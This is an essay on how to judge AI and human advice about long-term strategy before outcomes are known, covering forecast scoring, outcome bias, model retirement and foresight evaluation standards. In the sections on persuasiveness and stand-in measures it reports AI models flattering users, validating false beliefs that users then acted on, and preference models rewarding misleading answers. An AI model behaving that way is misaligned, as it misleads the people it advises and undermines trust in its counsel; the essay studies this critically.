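# Judging AI advice on long-term strategy before the results are known

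## Why the outcome comes too late to judge the adviser

Foresight, also known as futures studies or futures research, is the organised study of possible, probable and preferable futures, usually to inform a decision that must be made now. Ministries use it to plan power grids and armed forces, and companies use it to choose markets. BetterEvaluation's *Foresight evaluation*, a guide for people who assess public programmes, puts the typical horizon at more than five years. The hardest cases involve long-horizon advice, which is a recommendation whose main consequences appear a decade or more later.

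Until recently, only people gave advice on long-term strategy. Language models, which are AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer in text, now give it too, and ministers and chief executives have started to ask them for it. Unlike a weather forecast, which anyone can check the next day, advice about 2046 can't be checked until 2046, and much of it can't be checked even then.

### Forecasts, scenarios and recommendations

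A government deciding whether to order new nuclear reactors could ask a foresight team for a forecast, a scenario or a recommendation. A forecast gives a probability, such as a 30% chance that national electricity demand doubles by 2046. A scenario describes a possible path, such as one in which heat pumps and data centres spread, gas stays expensive, and the grid runs short in the winters of the late 2030s. A recommendation proposes an action, such as ordering four reactors this year. Foresight reports tend to mix all three, sometimes in one paragraph, but a judge has to treat them differently.

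Only the forecast can turn out plainly right or wrong, and only if its author worded it precisely. Futuribles' *Can a Foresight Exercise be Evaluated?*, a short guide from a French foresight organisation, requires a conjecture to be precise enough to refute at the end of its time-frame. "Energy will become a major challenge" would be too vague.

Scenarios are looser by design. The future never turns out exactly as anyone imagined, as BetterEvaluation points out, and a team normally writes several scenarios that contradict one another. Their value lies in helping planners prepare. In wind tunnelling, for instance, planners test one strategy against each scenario to see where it fails. A recommendation is even harder to judge, because its quality depends on what would have happened otherwise and on what the government wanted.

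### Scoring a forecast

Suppose that in January a forecaster gives a 70% chance that parliament will pass a carbon tax by 31 December. On that date the question resolves, meaning it gets a definite answer. That answer is the ground truth, the actual outcome used to score the forecast. The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The forecaster scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the tax passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

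The rule rewards honest forecasts. If the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*², which is lowest, and therefore best, when *q* equals *p*. If the true chance is 70%, an honest forecaster who states 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who exaggerates to 90% can expect 0.25.

On any one question, though, luck outweighs that difference. If the tax passes, which has a 70% chance in this example, the exaggerating rival scores 0.01 and beats the honest forecaster's 0.09. The honest forecaster's lead averages only 0.04 per question, and it takes about 80 separate questions of this kind for that lead to reach two standard errors, the customary threshold for ruling out chance. The method therefore works well when there are many questions that resolve soon, but long-term advice offers few questions, and they resolve late or never.

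### How the answer goes missing

The most obvious problem is delay. Gilbert (2026), in *How AI can transform policymaking*, describes a British case in which a delay of only two years did great damage. In 2014 the Ministry of Justice launched a £3.7 billion reform that handed low- and medium-risk offenders to 21 private companies on payment-by-results contracts. Reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody could tie it to a particular company, so there was no early signal that would have let anyone step in. The number of reoffences per reoffender rose by 22%, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million. The delay is much longer for a reactor ordered in 2026, which might start up in the late 2030s and run for decades after that. Gilbert adds that some policymakers deliberately choose a horizon so long that everyone responsible will have moved on before a result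 can embarrass them.

Waiting for the outcome does not help when judging the advice depends on knowing what would have happened without it. Before 1 January 2000, governments and firms spent heavily on repairing software that stored years as two digits. Little broke, either because the repairs worked or because the advisers had overstated the danger, and we cannot observe what would have happened without the repairs. Countries that spent less offer a rough comparison, but they differed in other ways. BetterEvaluation describes this as a persistent difficulty in the field, since much foresight aims to prevent something. It suggests asking whether the exercise plausibly contributed to a result, rather than trying to prove that it caused one. That is sensible, but it gives a much weaker verdict than a score would.

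Other decisions happen only once. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, after a gas crisis and with its own grid and politics. An adviser who gave a 70% chance that the closure would turn out to be the right decision by 2045 will get only one score, and the carbon-tax arithmetic shows that one score is little evidence of how good an adviser is.

Some predictions about company takeovers can be tested quickly because acquisitions are common and stock markets react fast. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introductory essay to a 2026 special issue of the journal *Strategy Science*, reports on a study by Kumar and colleagues that used market reactions to acquisitions to test predictions. The study found that machine-learning models trained on extensive historical data could outperform human decision-makers at this task. But the market's first reaction does not show whether a merger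 will still look wise twenty years later.

A self-altering forecast changes the outcome because people act on it. Early in 2018, officials in Cape Town warned of a "Day Zero" in April, when the city would have to shut off most household taps. Residents cut their water use, the date slipped back, the rains came, and the taps stayed on. A forecaster who had put 90% on Day Zero would have earned a very poor Brier score of 0.81, even though the warning may have been extremely useful. A forecast can also help cause the outcome it predicts. If a confident prediction that a bank will fail leads depositors to withdraw their money and the bank fails as a result, the forecaster gets an excellent score.

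One fix is to make the forecast conditional by saying that the taps will run dry by April if water use stays at its present level. This better reflects what the forecaster knows and avoids a misleading score. But once people cut their use, the condition no longer holds and the forecast can't be scored. Business strategy has the same problem because competitors react to a firm's moves, and advice about AI policy is especially prone to it.

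Some questions have no factual answer, so waiting for the outcome won't settle them. One example is how much people alive today should pay to prevent £1 million of flood damage a century from now. Economists answer by discounting, which shrinks a future sum by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, preventing the damage is worth about £370,000 today, and at 4% it is worth about £20,000. The choice of rate depends partly on facts, such as how much richer later generations are likely to be, and partly on a judgment about how much the living owe to people not yet born. Nothing that happens in the next hundred years will settle that judgment, so the correct rate will still be unknown when the century is over.

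van de Laar, in *AI is changing the policy cycle. Are policymakers ready?*, a 2026 article from the United Nations University, argues that AI models of likely outcomes can help take some of the politics out of choosing a policy. The same article holds that AI "cannot decide what is fair and equitable". Both claims can stand, but only if someone first separates the factual half of a question from the moral half. Long-horizon recommendations rarely come with that line drawn.

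### The adviser retires first

The AI system that gave the advice will be out of use long before the results are known, a problem that human advisers pose only in a mild form.

According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, fourteen months after its version date of 29 September 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 lasted exactly one year. Similarly, OpenAI shuts down the version of GPT-5 dated 7 August 2025 for software developers on 11 December 2026. OpenAI (2026) set a much earlier date, 13 February 2026, for removing it from ChatGPT.

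Human experts also retire, but an economist who advised a ministry in 2006 was recognisably the same adviser in 2016, and had time to build a reputation. At the current pace, a ministry that always moved to the replacement model would switch about fifteen times by 2046. A verdict on Sonnet 4.5's advice would then help the ministry judge the model in use only if the two models gave advice in much the same way, and there is little reason to assume they would after so many replacements.

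Preserving old models helps a little. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) for the long term and hopes to make past models public again at some point, though it acknowledges that retiring a model costs researchers their access for comparative studies. A future auditor would also need the instructions, the documents and whatever the model had looked up before it answered, all of which are easy to lose. For example, OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the closing date for both its stored, reusable customer prompts and its dashboard for evaluating models, and told customers to move that material elsewhere.

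AI advisers currently stay in use for about a year, so a test must finish within that time to help anyone choose one.

### Who already asks AI for advice

Governments already use AI in policymaking without such a test. The OECD's *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026) has the broadest count, covering 36 mostly rich countries but not the United States or Germany. Thirteen of the 36 reported using AI to support policymaking. Fifteen used generative AI to write reports or summaries that inform decisions, and thirteen used it to help draft policy documents. These figures come from a 2025 survey, so they probably understate present use. Only ten of the countries reported measuring anything their AI systems had achieved, and that figure covers every use in government, including chatbots and form-filling.

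The United Arab Emirates has gone much further. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government*, a September 2026 statement, announces a "Cabinet AI Advisor" made up of 32 specialised AI advisers. They assess the financial, economic, social and environmental impact of each matter before the cabinet and make recommendations. The statement covers confidentiality and cybersecurity, but not how anyone will find out whether the recommendations are good.

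AI use is less visible in Britain. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports from a freedom of information request that the Ministry of Defence leaves individual staff to verify what AI generates. Without central tracking, an auditor in 2046 would struggle even to work out which documents to check.

Officials also have to choose how to use AI to read policy documents. Turobov and Coyle (2026), in *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, tested four methods on 63 United Nations texts and found no technical criterion for preferring one. People had to choose, and that choice shapes the evidence a government later acts on.

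The World Economic Forum's *AI in Strategic Foresight* (2025), written with the OECD, surveyed 167 foresight practitioners from 55 countries. Two-thirds used AI in their work, and 63% of those users used it to develop scenarios. They valued it mainly for saving time, and many doubted that its output was reliable.

Capgemini Research Institute's *Inside the C-Suite* (2026) surveyed 500 top executives about high-stakes choices such as mergers and market entry. It found that 17% actively used AI to support those decisions and another 42% did so selectively. Capgemini sells AI consulting, so these figures call for some caution. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a working paper on the Atlanta Federal Reserve's website, draws on representative samples of almost 6,000 executives in four countries. It found that more than two-thirds of top executives used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours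 a week. The two findings are compatible, since an executive can consult a chatbot about a merger in that time.

Executives often ask AI for judgments that nobody can yet check. Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, has AI give draft strategies a letter grade, according to Capgemini Research Institute. The investment firm General Atlantic has put a non-voting AI called Ada on its investment committee, and Ada agrees with the human members 80–90% of the time. That figure doesn't show who is right in the remaining cases, where the advice could make a difference. BCG's *AI for CEOs* (2026) mentions leaders who use AI to assign probabilities while they stress-test a decision. Those probabilities could at least be given Brier scores later if someone recorded them with a precise question and a date.

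*Can AI Do Strategy?* argues that organisations will hand decisions to AI where they can measure its performance, however deep the reasoning involved. Its main example is algorithmic trading, where competition quickly pushed decisions towards machines once a verified metric showed that they did better. In strategy, feedback is slower, causes are harder to trace and goals are vaguer, so the paper predicts that delegation will wait for benchmarks, simulations and audits that can show the quality of a decision years before its results come in.

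That requirement seems right for delegation. Buying advice feels safe because a human keeps the final say, so AI advice has spread into cabinets and boardrooms ahead of the evidence that the essay would require for delegation. In Capgemini's survey, only 1% of executives said they would simply follow an AI recommendation that contradicted their own judgment. Yet advice can steer a decision without anyone deferring to it, by setting the options considered or the risks that people discuss.

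## Good advice, good outcomes and stand-in measures

If the outcome comes too late to judge an adviser, a ministry needs another standard for good advice. Decision analysts, who study choice under uncertainty, would call advice good if it was the best given what anyone could have known at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the psychologist Ward Edwards, who called a decision a bet and said that judging it must depend on "the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome".

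It is fair to blame an adviser for overlooking a published survey, but not for missing a coup that the plotters had not yet planned. Other cases are less clear, since a ministry could always have paid for one more study. A sensible reading of "could have known" includes whatever the adviser could have found with the time and money that the stakes justified. A language model with web search can find a lot, so a model that answers from memory when it should have looked something up falls short even if it remembers correctly.

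### Sound advice that fails

Suppose a government can buy a gas reserve for £1 billion. The reserve will prevent £10 billion of damage if a foreign supplier cuts off deliveries in the next ten years. On the best evidence, the chance of a cut-off is 30%, so the reserve prevents an expected £3 billion of damage. One adviser works this out and recommends buying it. Another skims a friendly press release from the supplier and recommends against it.

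The gas keeps flowing for the next ten years, so the careful adviser has cost the country £1 billion and the reckless one has saved it £1 billion. The careful adviser still gave the better advice, even though the reckless advice had a 70% chance of looking better afterwards. Most advice against buying insurance is also likely to look better afterwards, and a lot of long-term strategy is a form of insurance.

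Whether people follow advice is much easier to measure, but it is weak evidence of the advice's quality. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 75% later reported following its advice. Yet the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. Well-being is a crude test of career advice, but the 75% uptake would look like a great success to anyone who didn't also measure well-being.

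Persuasiveness is a slightly better guide. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which Landes and colleagues varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. So people respond to reasons, but advisers can also win them over in other ways. The same paper describes a benchmark by Cheng and colleagues, who found that several language models were more inclined than ordinary people to give advice that users wanted to hear. Human advisers are also tempted to please people. *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an online essay in favour of building AI strategic advisers, argues that the most popular public intellectuals are much better at marketing than at analysis. The essay names examples but gives no data.

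### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey showed in five experiments that people struggle to separate a good decision from a good result, even when they have every fact they need.

In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions. In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70 but kills 8% of patients. His physician decided to go ahead. Each student read two versions, spaced well apart, one in which the operation succeeded and one in which the man died. They rated the quality of the physician's thinking from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The decision averaged 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, and across all the matched cases the gap averaged 0.70 points. The researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no and one was unsure, but the seven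 still showed the bias.

A second experiment, with 41 people, tested whether the bias arises because a death draws attention to the arguments against operating. Participants' ratings of those arguments were consistent with this explanation when a physician chose surgery, but not when a patient did or when the decision concerned a diagnostic test, so it can explain only part of the bias.

The third experiment asked 40 people about 16 money gambles decided by a fair roulette wheel. The wheel ruled out the possibility that the person choosing knew something more, which readers of a medical story may suspect of the doctor. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who passed up a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300 scored 7.5 for his thinking if he won and −6.5 if he lost. If he took the guaranteed $200, he scored 15.1 when the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

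The fourth experiment is the most relevant to choosing an adviser, because Baron and Hershey asked 29 people to predict how competent a physician would be in future. Hospital staff performed the operations, so a death gave no information about the physician's skill as a surgeon. The researchers counted only the answers of people who agreed that outcomes shouldn't matter. Those people still rated physicians about 3.4 points higher on a 100-point scale after a good result.

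In the last experiment, 111 students each saw only one version of events. A fellow student chose between an ordinary deck of cards, half of them red, and a mystery deck of unknown mix, and a red card won $20 for both students. In one version, the fellow student tried the mystery deck, switched to the ordinary one and won both times. Afterwards, 13 participants were more willing to let that student choose for them again, and one was less willing. When the same choices lost both times, three were more willing and 12 were less willing. Yet the switch made more sense after a loss, since a black card suggests that the mystery deck contains many black cards.

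These samples were small, but the main result has held up. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had, which is large for a psychology experiment. The replication also complicates the original finding, because most participants thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 said that they shouldn't, and they were biased too. Many reviewers may therefore disagree if a ministry tells them to ignore results.

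Bringing in outsiders may not fix outcome bias. In an experiment reported in *Understanding outcome bias*, Brownback and Kuhn (2019) found that luck swayed people's judgments of workers even when they could observe the workers' effort perfectly. Using independent third parties did not eliminate the bias. Letting the judges control what they learned about luck didn't either, because they chose not to avoid the information.

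People who judge advice about 2046 today at least avoid this bias, because they don't yet know the outcome. Reviewers of past advice are at risk of it when they know what happened next.

### The case for judging by outcomes

Many people would reject the definition of good advice used here. They would argue that the outcome is the only thing an adviser can't make look better than it is. A skilled writer can make any memo look careful, and if failure can be excused as bad luck, incompetent advisers will escape blame along with unlucky ones.

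Baron and Hershey grant much of this. When a judge doesn't know what the adviser knew, a bad result is a fair reason for suspicion, especially if the adviser has a motive to mislead. After a space-shuttle accident, it is reasonable to start by assuming that somebody decided badly. They later criticised research on judgment by outcomes for failing to establish that such judgment is a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without settling whether it is a bias.

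Some evidence also suggests that judging people on their reasoning works less well as tasks get harder. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* reports three studies in which people combined several cues into a judgment. In simple tasks, people judged on their process did better than people judged on their results. That advantage did not carry over to more complex tasks, and strategy is complex. In a large geopolitical forecasting tournament in 2014–15, the organisers judged some forecasters only on accuracy and others only on how they reached their forecasts. The pooled forecasts of those judged on accuracy were better, averaging 0.28 against 0.33 on a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 (best) to 2.

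But that tournament had more than 130 questions, all of which resolved within ten months. A government with one reactor programme has no comparable set of forecasts to score. The objection is strongest where advisers can hide what they knew, and keeping better records would help more with that than waiting twenty years. Nobody can produce a full record of what an economist had in mind in 2006, but a ministry can store the question it put to a language model and every document the model retrieved.

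Distrust may explain some of the appeal of outcome tests. According to the review chapter *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, partisans in public debates tend to want no-excuses outcome tests for people they distrust and more forgiving process tests for people they trust.

A comment beneath *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* proposes a compromise in which people agree now that the most trusted AI evaluator available in ten years will grade today's strategy on a numerical scale. That evaluator might weigh the old evidence better than any judge could today. It would also have access to the outcome, so someone would first have to test it for outcome bias, perhaps by giving it the same advice with different invented outcomes, as Baron and Hershey did with their students.

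### How little one outcome tells

Suppose a ministry doesn't know whether its adviser is right 70% of the time or only 50%, and one of the adviser's recommendations succeeds. A success is 0.7 / 0.5 = 1.4 times as likely from the better adviser, so a ministry that started with even odds should now put the chance that it has the better adviser at 58%. If the recommendation had failed, that chance would have dropped to about 38%. It would take nine successes in a row to push the odds past 20 to 1.

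Real differences between advisers are probably smaller than that. Take an adviser who is right 60% of the time, which would be a valuable edge in strategy, and compare it with a coin flip. A standard test should pass the coin no more than 5% of the time and should pass the real adviser 80% of the time. The number of independent outcomes it needs is roughly

*n* = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × 0.49) / 0.1]² ≈ 150.

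Here 1.645 and 0.842 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to 5% and 80%. The standard deviation of a single outcome is 0.5 for the coin and 0.49 for the adviser, and their success rates differ by 0.1. Over 150 outcomes, the coin will be right 75 times on average and the adviser 90 times, and the pass mark is about 85.

An adviser who makes one major recommendation a month would need twelve and a half years to make 150, and the last results would arrive a decade or more after that. A language model could produce 150 recommendations in a morning, but the results would take just as long to arrive. The outcomes also have to be independent, because twenty recommendations about energy that all depend on the price of gas may provide little more evidence than one.

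Even a very long record can mislead a judge who counts successes and ignores the stakes. Over 150 separate decisions like the one about the gas reserve, the reckless adviser would be right about 105 times and the careful one only about 45. But following the careful adviser would cost £150 billion in total, while following the reckless one would cost about £450 billion.

### Choices the user does not regret

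Osmo Kuusi, a Finnish futures researcher, has suggested that good foresight lets its users make choices they won't later regret. This standard depends less on prediction. It has an advantage over checking whether users' expectations came true, because a future that nobody expected may still suit them very well. It also lets users apply their own values, which helps with questions that have no factual answer. Regret here is a feeling, whereas minimax regret, a rule for choosing the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall, uses a calculated gap. Kuusi and two colleagues also list six more practical criteria for judging a whole set of scenarios.

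Regret is a weak measure because people can only regret what they find out about. In the roulette experiment, participants marked a man down for taking the certain $200 once they learned that the gamble would have paid $300. Governments rarely learn what the option they rejected would have produced. Ministers who decided against a high-speed railway in 2026 will never see the towns that might have grown up along it, so they may be content with bad advice. People may also regret good advice, as the buyers of the unused gas reserve probably would.

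Bad advice can even prevent people from regretting it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude and found about 50 cases in which users adopted elaborate false beliefs that Claude had validated, such as conspiracy theories, and then appeared to act on them, for example by ending relationships. Most of these users said they still held the beliefs, rather than expressing regret. In about 50 other cases, users sent personal messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and they frequently regretted it at once. The study could only detect regret that a user voiced in the same conversation, so some may have come later. Even so, users regretted the messages, whose harm was quick and obvious, far more readily than the false beliefs.

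One improvement is to ask what users would regret if they knew everything relevant. For example, Kuusi and colleagues write that many people who died of lung cancer in the 1950s would probably have stopped smoking if they had known what we know now. This standard is fairer, but only a judge who already knows what the user missed can apply it.

### Three questions for a stand-in measure

In practice, a judge has to rely on a stand-in measure, something measurable now that takes the place of the unknown outcome, such as an expert panel's rating or a record of short-range forecasts. Anyone who proposes such a measure should be able to say whether it tracks good advice, whether it separates better advisers from worse ones, and whether it still does both once developers train advisers on it or buyers use it to select them.

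User approval can be a poor stand-in for good advice. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgments or actions that did not reflect their own values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common type appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among conversations that users rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline.

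A measure can track good advice in general and still be useless for choosing between advisers. Suppose a ministry uses a checklist to record whether a strategy paper states its assumptions, considers alternatives and cites evidence. Papers that meet these criteria may well be better on average than papers that don't. But if every model on the market can produce a paper that meets every criterion, the ministry can't use the checklist to choose between models.

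Training and selection are the hardest test for a stand-in measure, because they can break a real link between the measure and good advice. An experiment by the economist Moritz Loewenfeld shows how this can happen with people. Participants called agents chose between two lotteries on behalf of others, called principals, who then decided whether to pay them a bonus. One lottery was clearly better overall but paid less than the other in most cases. For example, suppose the prizes depend on the roll of a die. Lottery A pays £1 to £6, according to the number rolled. Lottery B pays £7 on a one, and £1 less than A on any other number. B has the same prizes as A except that its top prize is £7 instead of £6, but it pays less than A on five rolls out of six.

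The principals preferred the better lottery themselves, but the bonuses they paid gave agents an incentive to pick the worse one. The agents expected this, and most chose the better lottery anyway. The more strategically sophisticated agents were more likely to choose the worse one when they thought it would earn them more.

Training adjusts a language model's weights towards whatever scores well. If the score rewards something other than good advice, the model can learn to produce that, even if it has no information about the incentive. Developers often get this score from a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that its developers had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes gave a higher score to the answer with more potential to mislead or disempower the user.

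Selection has a similar effect even without any training. If twenty models give equally good advice and their scores differ only by chance, the top score will on average be nearly two standard deviations above the mean. A ministry that buys the top-scoring model will get no better advice than it would from any of the others.

These problems explain why a measure can pass all three questions for people and still fail for AI systems. A measure transfers if its link to good advice, found or assumed for people, also holds for AI systems. For people, that link often depends on effort. Until recently, a clear forty-page strategy with accurate references took weeks to write, and a person who could write one had usually learned a good deal about the subject along the way. Readers could reasonably treat the polish as a sign of knowledge. A language model can produce the same polish in minutes whether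 or not its advice is sound, so readers can infer little about its advice from the old evidence about human authors.

The difference can also help the tester. Many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their rating of the earlier version of a case and repeated it, which probably hid some of their bias. A language model with its memory features switched off doesn't remember earlier conversations, so a tester can give it the same case a thousand times, changing one detail each time.

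## How futures researchers judge the process and use of foresight

Futures researchers have argued about how to tell good foresight from bad since at least 1981, and few of them propose waiting for the outcome. Most propose process criteria, which are standards for how advice is produced and argued. Others ask whether a study was used in a decision or changed what its readers noticed. Both approaches measure the quality of advice only indirectly.

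### Amara's questions

Roy Amara, who led the Institute for the Future, a Californian research organisation, set out an early list of criteria in an article, "How to Tell Good Work from Bad". *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report* (Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022), written for the Association of Professional Futurists, summarises his general criteria as conceptual explicitness, analytical clarity and useful objectives. Amara also asked whether the work produces or guides action. A study of electricity demand in 2046 might meet these criteria if it said whether "demand" includes power from household solar panels, let readers follow its reasoning from car sales to power stations, and gave a grid planner something to act on.

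Amara asked different questions about possible, probable and preferable futures. A possible future has to be consistent with itself and with known physical principles. For a probable one, he asked whether the same inputs would give the same result again, and whether the result would hold under different conditions and assumptions. He said authors who describe a preferable future should declare which goals they favour, who gains and loses, and how they trade the present against the future, which for an economist would mean stating a discount rate.

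He thought that accuracy was not necessarily the most useful sign of a good forecast, and that a plausible link between the available information and the result mattered more. This fits the definition of good advice as the best that anyone could have given at the time. But repeatability is a weak test of plausibility, because a population model with the wrong birth rate will give the same wrong answer every time.

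### Open to checking by argument

The most detailed standards come from the Netzwerk Zukunftsforschung, an association of futures researchers in German-speaking countries. Some members began work on them in 2010 because they felt the field had no commonly accepted standards. Seven of these members drew up a list, and ten more people helped turn it into a handbook, which has three groups of standards.

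One group of criteria is specific to studying the future. Researchers should admit that they construct their pictures of the future from present knowledge, and they should distinguish possible, probable and preferable futures. They should also design the work around the interests of the people who will shape that future, and draw on several disciplines and on people outside universities. Another group covers the ordinary rules of research, such as stated aims, suitable methods, a sound theory and reasoning that outsiders can follow. The remaining group concerns usefulness. Researchers should make the work relevant to practice, understand their audience, present results in a form that people can pass on, identify possible lines of action and manage the project competently.

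The most important standard for judging advice early is "argumentative verification". Nobody can yet check a statement about 2050 against what happens that year, so its author has to expose its assumptions, and how they fit together, to other people's objections. The German term, *argumentative Prüfbarkeit*, is more modest than the English one. It means roughly that people can check the claim by argument, without implying that anyone has verified it.

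Suppose a report concludes that a country will need four new reactors by 2046. Grunwald, who wrote the handbook's chapter on this standard, distinguishes between the ingredients of such a claim and its composition. The ingredients might include 2% annual growth in demand and the closing dates of old power stations. A critic could object that demand has grown by only 0.5% a year for a decade. Another might accept every ingredient but object to the composition, because it assumes that peak demand will grow as fast as total demand, which cheap batteries could prevent.

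A claim that survives such objections deserves some trust, but how much depends on the critics. If they all assume that gas will stay cheap, they won't challenge a report for assuming the same. Many reports never reach outside critics because clients who pay for foresight often keep it confidential.

### Six criteria for a map of the future

Osmo Kuusi proposed judging foresight by whether its users later regret their choices. He also worked with Kerstin Cuhls and Karlheinz Steinmüller on criteria that a reviewer can apply sooner. The three researchers judge the whole set of futures that a study describes, which they call a Futures Map. The map includes how the futures connect to the present and to one another, when each might happen, and how possible and desirable each is. They object to studies that collect only the trends and early signs pointing towards one favoured future.

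When researchers judge the whole map, one event can make two contradictory scenarios more plausible. Suppose a study of the energy market contains one scenario in which renewables take over and another in which oil producers fight back by pumping more. Then a Chinese firm starts selling very cheap solar panels. Kuusi and his colleagues argue that both scenarios become more plausible, because cheap panels help renewables and also give oil producers a reason to retaliate. Both can become more plausible at once because a future in which little changes becomes less so.

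Under two of their six criteria, a map should contain many futures that might matter to the client, including the ones that matter most. Under two more, it should take account of every kind of fact that could cause change, including faint early signs, and use as few scenarios as possible. Under the last two, many kinds of people should be able to understand and use the map, and the main clients should understand it and benefit from it.

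Which futures matter depends partly on how far ahead the client is looking. Kuusi gives the example of a commuter who prefers to drive, takes the train if the car is unavailable, and cycles if neither is available. The car is unavailable on one trip in ten and the train on one in a hundred, so if the two are independent, the commuter needs the bicycle on one trip in a thousand. That hardly matters for tomorrow's trip, but over 50 trips the chance of needing the bicycle at least once is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or nearly 5%, and Kuusi suggests that it then belongs on the map. By the same arithmetic, a flood with a 1% chance each year has about a 21% chance of occurring at least once between 2026 and 2050.

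The criteria conflict with one another. Adding scenarios widens the range but makes the map less economical. Plain language helps the public but may leave out complications the client needs. Some clients would prefer a map their competitors can't understand.

For this reason Kuusi and his colleagues don't add up the scores. They rank one study above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and at least as good on all the others, which economists call Pareto dominance. A total score would need weights, such as how many extra futures a study must cover to make up for confusing one reader, and no single set of weights suits every client. Weather forecasting is a clear case of improvement. A modern three-day forecast uses richer evidence and leaves fewer outcomes open than one from the 1950s, so it is better on both evidence criteria.

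When different teams produce studies, one study will seldom beat another on all six criteria. If ties never happened and doing well on one criterion had no bearing on the others, the chance that either of two equally good teams would win on all six is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%. Ties would raise that figure, as would a tendency for teams to do everything well or everything badly. The conflicts between the criteria would lower it.

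### Two studies of future hospitals

Suppose a health ministry has to decide how many hospitals to build and orders two studies of medical care in 2050. *Nine Futures* is 240 pages long and technical, while *Three Futures* is 20 pages long and written in plain language.

| Criterion | *Nine Futures* | *Three Futures* | Better study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many relevant futures | Nine, including one in which most patients recover at home | Three | *Nine Futures* |
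| The most important futures | Includes a severe shortage of nurses | Includes a severe shortage of nurses | Tie |
| Facts that could cause change | Ageing, migration of nurses, drug research, a small trial of home sensors | Ageing, migration of nurses | *Nine Futures* |
| Few scenarios | Nine, several of them close variants | Three, all distinct | *Three Futures* |
| Many kinds of readers | Hard going for most people | Easy to follow | *Three Futures* |
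| The main client | Ministry planners can use it | Ministry planners can use it | Tie |

Each study does better on two criteria, so we can't use the criteria to rank one above the other. Even the result for economy is open to dispute, because that criterion compares how many scenarios two studies need to make sense of the same facts, and *Nine Futures* covers more facts.

Suppose *Three Futures* added the home-sensor trial to one of its existing scenarios without becoming harder to read. The new version would be better than the old one on facts and equal on everything else, so it would rank higher than the old one. It still wouldn't outrank *Nine Futures*. The criteria therefore seem more useful to an author revising a draft than to a ministry choosing between competing reports.

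Knowing the purpose of a study can help a reader choose between the two reports. Kuusi and his colleagues suggest that exploratory work needs range and a wide base of facts, while work meant to narrow down options needs the most important futures, few scenarios and a client who understands them. A ministry that is still working out what to worry about should therefore prefer *Nine Futures*. But it should decide the purpose before reading either report, because otherwise it could choose the purpose that favours the building plan it already wanted.

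Range is also a poor way to tell advisers apart if a language model can produce fifty new possibilities in a minute. Kuusi and his colleagues accept that a map improves when someone adds a relevant new possibility, even before anyone has checked it against the facts. That is reasonable when imagining new futures is the hard part.

### Judging foresight by its use

A study could meet all these criteria and still go unread. Some evaluators therefore judge a study by its use, examining what happened after it was delivered. In the hospital example, they might check whether the ministry changed its building plan, whether planners began to track nurse migration, and whether staff could run the next exercise themselves.

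Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, gives particular weight to skills. Parkkonen's *How can futures work and foresight be evaluated?* (around 2019) recommends looking at how people's ability to think about the future develops, as well as at the knowledge an exercise produces. This means asking how aware individuals are of possible developments and whether this awareness affects their decisions. Organisations can be assessed on how prepared they are and how they use foresight.

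Gardner, Barela and Bontoux (2024), in *Applying Evaluation Thinking and Practice to Foresight*, match the evaluation questions to the purpose of the exercise. If the purpose was to support a plan, an evaluator can ask how the planners considered alternative developments. If it was to create a shared vision, the evaluator can compare how well separate departments worked together before and after. They also warn that sponsors may set unreachable goals and then overlook smaller, worthwhile gains.

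Showing that foresight caused a change is harder than showing that a change took place. The Association of Professional Futurists task force suggests writing a theory of change, which sets out the steps by which an exercise should lead to a result, so that an evaluator can check the early steps without waiting for the last one. It also suggests adapting the Bradford Hill criteria, which epidemiologists use to judge whether something such as a chemical causes a disease. One criterion is that the cause must come before the effect.

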